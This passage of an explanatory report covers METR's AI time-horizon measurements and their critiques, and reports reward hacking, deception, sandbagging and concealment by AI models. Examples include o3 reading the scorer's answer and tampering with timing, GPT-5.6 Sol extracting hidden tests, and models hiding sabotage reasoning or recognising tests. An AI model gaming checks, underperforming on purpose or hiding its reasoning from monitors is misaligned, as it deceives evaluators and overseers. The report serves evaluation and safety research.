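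For AI systems, average task difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have become ten times as long.

In the flat stretch, a model's success rate hardly changes with task length. It may stay near 50% for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a tiny improvement can move the point where the curve crosses 50% from 2 minutes to 30. The new method gave substantially different results for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of those results fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The method made little difference for the strongest models.

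Nguyen and Fithian tested their approach by predicting results on task families they had left out when fitting the spline. Both versions of the approach did better than METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy, even after Nguyen and Fithian improved the formula by giving every model the same steepness. They don't dispute the exponential trend, since their calculations don't use the models' release dates.

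They also found that METR's chart may measure something slightly different from its label. Their method gives each AI system a unitless ability score based on all its results. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's assumption of a straight line makes its horizon behave like a general ability score expressed in minutes. The chart can therefore rank models and show their progress correctly even where the number of minutes is wrong.

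Difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans, up to about a day, but there's no particular reason it should keep doing so when METR adds longer tasks. If 40-hour tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 20-hour ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in the models. If they are far harder, horizons will appear to stall.

### Other measures from the same data

Estimates at 80% reliability are less certain than those at 50%. Moss (2026) estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. But in METR's own tests, some curves gave recent models 80% horizons up to twice as long as the published ones. Both analyses used the same records, so the disagreement comes from how they modelled the differences between tasks of equal length.

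A more optimistic re-analysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defined a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners, instead of using a fixed success rate. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The paper projected that models would reach human level around 2026 or 2027.

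The baseliners' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Once a model's curve is close to theirs, a small improvement moves the crossing point a long way, so this kind of horizon will grow very quickly as models approach human performance. But METR considers the baseliners' measured reliability artificially low because so many of them gave up early. With a fairer human standard, the models would fall behind people at shorter task lengths.

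### The case for an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They dated the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, to 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

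The two groups measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues used the horizon in minutes and squared the errors. Being wrong by a factor of two is then an error of a few seconds for GPT-2 but more than an hour for GPT-5, so their result depends almost entirely on the last few models. Measured in minutes, growth from late 2024 to late 2025 looked close to a straight line, as it does in the middle of an S-curve.

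This type of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI released o3 shortly before 6 June 2025 and GPT-5 shortly after. METR's larger suite gives them horizons of about 2 and 3.6 hours, so the ceiling should be between 4 and 7 hours. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. That estimate alone could be wrong, since its interval begins at 5.3 hours, but Mythos Preview had a horizon above 16 hours three months later, so the simple S-curve has failed.

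Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It separates the basic ability that language models acquire from more data and computing power from the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train for directly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

horizon = constant × basic ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the formula multiplies the abilities, rapid growth in reasoning can make up for slowing growth in basic ability, and their product can look exponential until the last S-curve flattens. The researchers put the inflection points at November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They concluded that progress would plateau without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

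This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, so results from the first half of the year don't show which is more accurate. Opus 4.6 was well above the exponential trend, and therefore above this forecast. The two forecasts separate after July, and Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November 2026. Another breakthrough could reconcile that finding with the model, but the model doesn't predict when breakthroughs happen, so the same explanation would fit almost any result.

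Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. METR notes on its time-horizon page that when data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences between measurements can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

### Using other benchmarks to fill the gap

When METR has no reliable horizon for a model, forecasters often estimate one from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates using statistical ideas from exam analysis.

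Benchmarks are hard to combine because they differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Suppose model A scores 80% on an old benchmark and model C scores 40% on a new one. These scores alone don't show which model is better. But if model B scored 50% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one, then A and C both did better than B, and the new benchmark is harder. When many models and benchmarks overlap in this way, a program can estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

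The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, because researchers can add harder ones and link them to the old ones through models tested on both. But Fithian and Nguyen point out that the index has no external unit such as hours of human work, so a score on it is harder to interpret than a time horizon.

A forecaster can convert the index to hours by plotting index scores against the logarithms of METR horizons, for models that have both, and fitting a line. The line then gives a predicted horizon for any other model with a score. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) did this with a similar combined score in April 2026, a month before METR published its result for Mythos Preview. Among 14 reasoning models, the score explained 97.7% of the variation in horizons, and the line predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. METR's result was compatible with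 this prediction but too imprecise to be a real test of it.

Small errors grow quickly when the line extends past the measured models. Suppose the best measured model has a horizon of 12 hours, and a new model scores ten points higher. The new model's horizon is 48 hours if five points correspond to one doubling, and 38 hours if six points do. If the first model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, both estimates are more than double what they should be.

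A close fit among the measured models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons behave like a general ability score, so a line relating them to another ability score will naturally fit well. The fit doesn't show that a model with a converted horizon of 48 hours can complete half of all 48-hour tasks, because METR's suite has no tasks that long to test it on.

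## Models that cheat on tasks or recognise a test (2025–2026)

Even where METR has enough hard tasks, a model can pass some of them by cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a fault in the test environment, or by using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. This is also called reward hacking, because developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn any trick that produces one. METR's own tests give the model no reward, but METR thinks that models pick up the habit in training and repeat it on tasks that look similar.

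METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program had to calculate running totals, so that the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. METR's scoring software worked out the right answer, compared it with o3's and timed o3's program. o3's program looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out instead of calculating it, and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to produce correct totals almost instantly.

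o3 could often tell that this wasn't what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its tricks were acceptable.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several extra instructions on the RE-Bench task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, with 20 attempts for each, and counted how often o3's first reply described a plan to cheat. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts with the original instructions, and in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, though the increase could be due to chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, but it may have noticed that the story was contrived.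 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of these results.

METR's human baseliners could also have earned more by cheating, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR sees occasionally.

### How METR looks for cheating

In 2025, METR used two automatic checks for cheating. On RE-Bench, where scores have no upper limit, it looked for implausibly high scores. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so an agent that cheats gets the same score as one that does the work perfectly. For those tasks, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the records of the attempts and report anything suspicious. Both checks raised many false alarms, so METR's staff reviewed the flagged attempts by hand.

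To see how much the checks missed, METR ran both on the same set of RE-Bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases of cheating. The AI reviewer found four of them and the search for high scores found three. Both may have missed other cases, so METR warned that its counts could be far too low.

METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. Agents can read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench tasks, which makes it easier to exploit and may also give them the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them.

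Reviewers can't always agree on what counts as cheating. In one task, o3 often assumed that its environment contained the answers to some programming problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating, although the answers weren't there. It excluded from its count another task that allows only a few mathematical operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored well, but METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting a gap in the scoring or had forgotten the rule.

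In METR's current procedure, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and staff flag others. Several people then review the flagged attempts and agree on any score changes before METR fits its curve. METR normally scores a successful cheat as a failure. This hardly affects a model's time horizon when fewer than 1% of attempts involve cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The result depended entirely on the rule when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

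METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Question it answers | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | How long are the tasks that Sol completes as intended? | 11.3 hours |
| Drop the attempts | How well does Sol do in the attempts where it doesn't cheat? | 71 hours |
| Count as success | How long are the tasks on which Sol gets a passing score by any means? | Over 270 hours |

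An employer who wants finished work would care about the 11.3-hour figure. It may understate Sol's ability, because Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly. It could also overstate Sol's ability if METR's reviewers missed some of the cheating.

The figure of over 270 hours partly reflects Sol's skill at finding loopholes, which matters to anyone worried about a model that ignores its instructions. But Sol found these loopholes in METR's test environments, and a real 270-hour project may contain nothing similar, so the figure is not evidence that Sol could complete such a project.

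Dropping the attempts in which Sol cheated would give an unbiased result only if cheating had nothing to do with whether Sol could do the task. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It completes two honestly, fails two and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR drops the six attempts. If the agent cheats mainly when it gets stuck, most of those six attempts would otherwise have been failures, and 50% is too high. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, even on tasks it could do, 50% may be too low.

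There is some evidence that agents cheat when they get stuck. In its review of four AI companies in early 2026, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them.

Dropping the attempts in which Sol cheated also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about its horizon, because Sol had cheated in every attempt at them. METR then had to fit the curve to shorter tasks and the remaining long ones. The confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five and a half years of full-time work. When METR counted cheating as failure, the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours.

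METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it had reached the second of OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below the first threshold as well.

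The 11.3-hour figure fits METR's conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and below Claude Mythos's. Still, METR's conclusion rests on weaker evidence than a measured horizon would have provided. A trend can't rule out that a particular model is an exception, and the benchmark scores came from the company that wanted to release the model.

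### Why less cheating could be bad news

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and told it about incidents in which Sol misbehaved inside the company, including some in which the model tried to conceal what it had done. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions.

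METR said that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training could explain the decline, but so could cheating that the monitors miss.

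An evaluator can't separate these explanations by counting detected cheats, but knowing how the developer reduced the number would help. In 2025, METR recommended that developers repair the scoring program whenever they discover a cheat, instead of punishing the model for it. If a developer punishes only the cheating it detects, the cheating it misses still earns a reward. Outsiders can't tell which approach a developer took unless it shows them its training methods.

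### Suspecting a test and failing it on purpose

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less capable. Sandbagging is the bigger problem for an argument that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails a task on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do it. Sol's cheating is at least mild evidence against sandbagging in those attempts, since cheating would not help a model that was trying to fail.

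Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Sandbagging also requires the model to have a reason to do badly and to act on it. If a model suspects a test but still does its best, its measured time horizon remains valid.

Tests of behaviour are easier to spoil than tests of ability. If a model avoids deception because it recognises a test, researchers can't assume that it will be honest at other times. In February 2026, METR wrote that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better in response. It said capable models might also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, and it improved its monitors for catching this.

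METR's main check is to have an AI model read the transcripts, the records of what the agent wrote and did. To try this on reasoning that outsiders normally can't see, METR wrote a classifier for cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3. OpenAI sent back the 15 most suspicious cases and ten others chosen at random. METR read the flagged cases and confirmed that o3 had been reasoning about cheating. In separate experiments in 2025, METR gave models clues to the answers. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect the clue's use from that reasoning.

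Evaluators who read only what a model tells its users can miss signs of sabotage. AISI tested how models continued from a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. In the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match its behaviour 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview could reason about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. AISI doesn't know why its rate was so much higher.

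Evaluators can also compare a model's results across benchmarks. If a model does badly on METR's tasks but well on similar ones, METR has a reason to investigate. This wouldn't catch a model that held back by a similar amount everywhere, so METR also questions developers about training, as it did for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one AI research task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. The model did very well on the task. A strong result achieved without cheating shows that a model has at least that much ability, even if it could have done better.

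### What evaluators found in 2025 and 2026

METR saw GPT-5 recognise some tests but found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Apollo Research originally found that GPT-5 was less likely to deceive when it recognised a test. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research no longer treats this correlation as clear evidence that recognising the test made GPT-5 honest. The correlation could also arise, for example, because an unconvincing scenario makes a model suspicious and gives it little reason to deceive anyone.

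Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, appeared more aware of being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

The highest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend. This doesn't mean the model was sure. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use, because if Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility just as often during real work, doing so wouldn't help it tell the two apart.

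Anthropic measured how often a model's awareness of a test appeared to shape its choices. For each transcript in its automated audits of behaviour, an investigator used interpretability tools, which give some information about a model's internal activity, and a judge scored the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape an actual choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

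A model that suspects a test might be more careful, mention its suspicion or try harder, so neither 96% nor 43% is a rate of sandbagging. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

This is hard to estimate from ordinary test results. If a model raises the possibility of a test in 96 of 100 attempts, only four attempts remain for comparison, and the model may have suspected one in those too without writing it down. Researchers would need to vary how much a situation resembles a test while keeping everything else the same. METR has considered building highly realistic simulations for this, but doesn't know whether that is feasible.

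Experts can therefore disagree about why a model's behaviour improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may be better at acting covertly.

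There is now strong evidence that models suspect that some tasks are tests. None of these findings shows a model deliberately failing one of METR's timed tasks, but this is reassuring only if the evaluators would have noticed a deliberate failure.

### Horizons without written reasoning

Evaluators are more likely to notice that a model is cheating or has recognised a test if the model has to write down its reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it normally works through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. In early 2026, METR found that the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI depended on written reasoning for hard tasks and couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without it. METR therefore thought that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work.

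Researchers can test how much a model depends on written reasoning by making it answer immediately, then fitting the usual curve to find its 50% horizon without written steps. Think Fast, a suite built for this purpose, has 37 benchmarks that include mathematics, logic puzzles and programming questions. For 31 of them, the model has to answer with a single token. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes on these short-answer tests.

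The suite was too easy for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The fitted curve put Astra's horizon at two and a half hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problems in the suite. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of the problems. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range of roughly 8 minutes to an hour.

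The top of that range depends heavily on the number of imaginary benchmarks. Using three instead of ten raises it from about an hour to about five hours. One critic saw no reason to assume that Astra would fail every problem longer than two hours, since its success rate on real problems didn't fall steadily with length. The bottom of the range has better support. When the researchers instead removed every benchmark that Astra had nearly mastered, they got about nine minutes, which is probably too low.

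A single horizon also hides large differences between types of problem. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, but more than two and a half hours for judging whether another agent's actions were suspicious.

AISI found a similar improvement in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind these results, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

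This limits what an evaluator can learn from a transcript. If a model can solve a 20-minute problem without writing anything, it may do about that much reasoning before any one action without the transcript showing it. Wondering whether a task is a test probably takes much less. So if a model never mentions a test in its transcript, that is weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one than it was with earlier models.

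Transcripts are still useful. These experiments measure what Astra can do when researchers stop it from writing, not how much it leaves out when it is free to write. The problems are also short and self-contained. In a software project of many hours, an agent has to write and run code, and evaluators can inspect every command. A long plan would be harder to keep out of that record than a single thought.

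## Longer tasks and tasks without automatic scoring (November 2026)

By autumn 2026, METR needed longer tasks to measure the best models at all. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, whose longest tasks take people about 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 30 hours in the previous suite. METR also added open-ended tasks that people have to judge because no program can score them.

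### Rating a task that takes five weeks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. For the new suite, METR recruited specialists at $200 to $350 an hour and collected formal baselines on only three tasks. At those rates, a single attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000. If half the people failed after working the full time, three successful baselines on one such task would cost $240,000 to $420,000.

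Recruiting is also harder because many programmers no longer want to work without AI, as METR found in its trial of developers' productivity. Allowing AI tools would attract more people, but METR would then be timing a person and an AI system together, and the ratings would shrink as the tools improved, even if the tasks stayed the same.

Most of the human times in the new suite are therefore estimates, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, points out. The three baselines provide a check on such estimates, but a weak one. METR had found earlier that about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. If the errors on three tasks are independent, averaging them reduces the factor to:

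4^(1/√3) ≈ 2.2

So even if the specialists' times were exactly right, METR would know only to within about a factor of two how much its estimates were generally too long or too short. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the factor of four comes from shorter tasks and estimators have more to overlook in a project of several weeks.

An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the trend as well as the individual horizons. Suppose the best measured horizon grows from 5 hours to 40 hours in a year, doubling every four months. If METR had rated every long task at twice its true length, the best horizon at the end of the year would be 20 hours, and the doubling time would be six months.

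ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error of this kind in the old suite. Such an error is more likely in the new suite, because METR timed people on many of the short tasks but estimated how long people would take on most of the long ones.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

Using the old and new tasks together, Kinniment and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. At 3.6 months, the horizon becomes about ten times as long each year:

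2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

It becomes five and a half times as long at the slow end of the interval and more than 50 times as long at the fast end.

In January, METR had found doubling times of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The new interval contains both figures, so it is not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down since January. It excludes the seven-month doubling time reported in the March 2025 paper.

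Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. That is close to METR's later estimates for recent models, but the first paper found a longer doubling time. A reader who compares four months with 3.6 would conclude that the doubling time had barely changed since 2025, although METR's estimate has roughly halved.

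Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. If this refers to the 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally do, Astra's horizon is about 40 hours.

That is at the high end of what Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast in January for the end of 2026, but well below the 100 hours or more she guessed in March.

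Cotra raised the forecast partly because agents had already done some much longer projects, such as writing a web browser, writing a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine) and porting a giant game. Each would take a person weeks or months. The agents' results were imperfect but better than expected from their measured horizons. She described these tasks as very well specified. An agent writing a compiler can run thousands of test programs and see which ones fail, whereas most month-long jobs have no such tests. Horizons measured on a suite of such projects would probably be far longer than those measured on ordinary work.

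### Tasks that cost more

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models did somewhat worse on more expensive tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length. A 40-hour task costs $8,000 if it needs a specialist who charges $200 an hour and $14,000 if it needs one who charges $350, but both tasks have the same position on METR's scale.

One possible explanation is that expensive specialists have rarer knowledge, which is harder for models to replace than hours of work. If so, task length leaves out part of what makes a task difficult for an AI system.

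The effect on the economic value of an agent's work may be small. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the $8,000 tasks and 40% of the $14,000 tasks, and there are equally many of each. It completes half of the hours and about 47% of the value:

(0.6 × 8,000 + 0.4 × 14,000) / 22,000 ≈ 47%

The difference matters more if a few very expensive tasks delay everything else, as they might in a research project that depends on one specialist.

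### Reaching 200 hours

According to Kinniment and colleagues, a simple extension of the trend reaches a 50% horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3), or a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. The trend line would therefore have been at 40 hours in early November 2026, which fits the result for Astra.

The same starting point gives quite different dates with other doubling times:

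| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a 200-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (fast end of the interval) | 52 times | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 10 times | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months (slow end of the interval) | 5.5 times | October 2027 |
| 7 months (March 2025 trend) | 3.3 times | March 2028 |

The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in November was 20 hours instead of 40, the date when it reaches 200 hours is delayed by one doubling time, to about November 2027.

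In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours). The new line passes that point in June 2027, more than a year before their main forecast interval begins. This date agrees better with their alternative forecast, which they based on the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025.

For the July date to be right, the exponential trend has to continue for about eight more months, and METR's estimated times for the longest tasks have to be roughly accurate. Difficulty for AI systems also has to keep rising steadily with task length between 40 and 200 hours, without a flat stretch like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

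METR may also be unable to confirm the date when it comes. Measurements on the old suite became unreliable above 16 hours, about half the length of its longest task. If the same fraction holds for the new suite, measurements will become unreliable at around 107 hours, which the trend line reaches in April 2027. The limit could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the new tasks are close to the maximum length.

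A model with a 200-hour horizon would also still fail many tasks. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so a model that completed half of all 200-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 40 hours. An 80% horizon of 200 hours would require a 50% horizon of about 1,000 hours, which the trend reaches in March 2028. That date is more doubtful than the earlier one, given Naam's evidence that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than such trends imply.

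### Designing an evaluation and judging an argument

All of these figures come from tasks on which METR can clearly tell success from failure. AI research also includes decisions that nobody can check immediately, such as which research direction to pursue. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, so models may improve more slowly at such work than at programming and mathematics.

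METR therefore included some tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

Kinniment and colleagues call some of the AI-built evaluation tasks "borderline-useful", but Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

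Both descriptions can be true if the best designs are now borderline and METR's staff still didn't find one they clearly wanted to use. Someone who read only the press version would miss a year of improvement. But "borderline above the bar" could wrongly suggest that METR can now hand this work to a model.

How much a result of zero means depends on the number of designs. Suppose the researchers had scored ten designs by one model and rejected all of them. If a quarter of the model's designs were useful on average, this would still happen about 6% of the time:

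0.75^10 ≈ 0.06

Fifty rejections in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a model that produced useful designs more than about 6% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of being rejected every time.

An AI system with a low success rate can still be useful if its work is quick to check. If one design in ten is useful and a researcher can judge each in an hour, the researcher finds a good one every ten hours on average, which may be faster than inventing one. If judging a design means building it and running several models on it, checking the nine bad ones could take more time than the good one saves.

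The result also needs a human comparison. METR's researchers presumably reject many of their own early ideas, so, as in METR's study of code changes, models should be held to people's acceptance rate rather than to 100%. METR did compare models with people on the philosophical arguments, and the models did worse.

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so models' verdicts on them have to be scored against people's judgements. People disagree, which limits how high anyone can score, so the gap between models and people is more informative than the models' score alone. If two experts give the same verdict on only 70% of arguments, a model that agrees with each of them 65% of the time is nearly as good as an expert, although its score looks poor, while a model that agrees with each of them 40% of the time is clearly worse.

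If models' judgement stays weak, researchers will have to keep making the important decisions, which limits the speed-up just as checking code does. If decisions take a fifth of the time on a project, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if agents do the rest instantly.

### Human graders in place of a scoring program

With human graders, METR can test work that it previously had to leave out. The researchers who score the evaluation designs would also be the ones using them, so their scores should closely reflect how useful the designs are in practice. A model is also less likely to score well because it trained on very similar problems.

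Human graders are also harder to cheat in some ways. A model can't raise its score by reading the answer from a scoring program's memory, as o3 did. But it might still impress a grader with a polished description of an evaluation that turns out to be seriously flawed when someone runs it.

The main disadvantage is the time grading takes. METR usually makes about 1,000 attempts per model. If a researcher needed half an hour to grade each attempt, grading one model would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. METR can avoid this by using fewer tasks and attempts, but chance then has more influence on the results. Faisal notes that the new suite has few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

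Graders also make mistakes, and these affect the 50% and 80% horizons differently. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly accepts 10% of bad work. If p is the model's true success rate, the measured rate is:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A true success rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, so the 50% horizon doesn't change. But the model needs a true rate of 87.5% to get a measured rate of 80%. On METR's curve with a steepness of β = 0.6, this roughly halves the measured 80% horizon.

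If the graders are instead too strict, rejecting 10% of good work but never accepting bad work, the 50% horizon also falls, by about 23%. Strictness can also change over time. If METR's researchers expect more from an evaluation as their methods improve, models will seem to improve more slowly than they do. Having the same people regrade some old designs alongside the new ones would reveal this, but it would add to the cost.

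Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also said that much more work was needed for a fuller understanding (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year is progress, but these descriptions aren't numerical, so METR can't use them to calculate a doubling time or estimate when a model will be comfortably above the bar.

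## Evaluators inside the companies and the decisions that rest on them (2026)

Evaluators can't measure a model they can't run, however long the tasks in their suite are. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Outsiders who study only public models therefore see progress late and may misjudge its speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise didn't change pace. Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models make that view hard to defend. METR has argued since January 2025, in a post listed in its *Updates*, that testing models before their public release doesn't adequately manage the risk.

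A task score also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research at the company that owns it. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate that speedup from a single figure Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done.

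Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose it made up a third of a researcher's work, and the rest went no faster. A standard economic formula, called Cobb–Douglas, then gives this increase in the researcher's output:

8^(1/3) = 2

If coding made up half the work, the increase would be 8^(1/2), or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in coding is only fourfold, and the first answer falls from 2 to about 1.6. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

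Only the companies have the records that could settle such arguments. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies, partly by using such records, and first carried it out in early 2026.

### Four companies in early 2026

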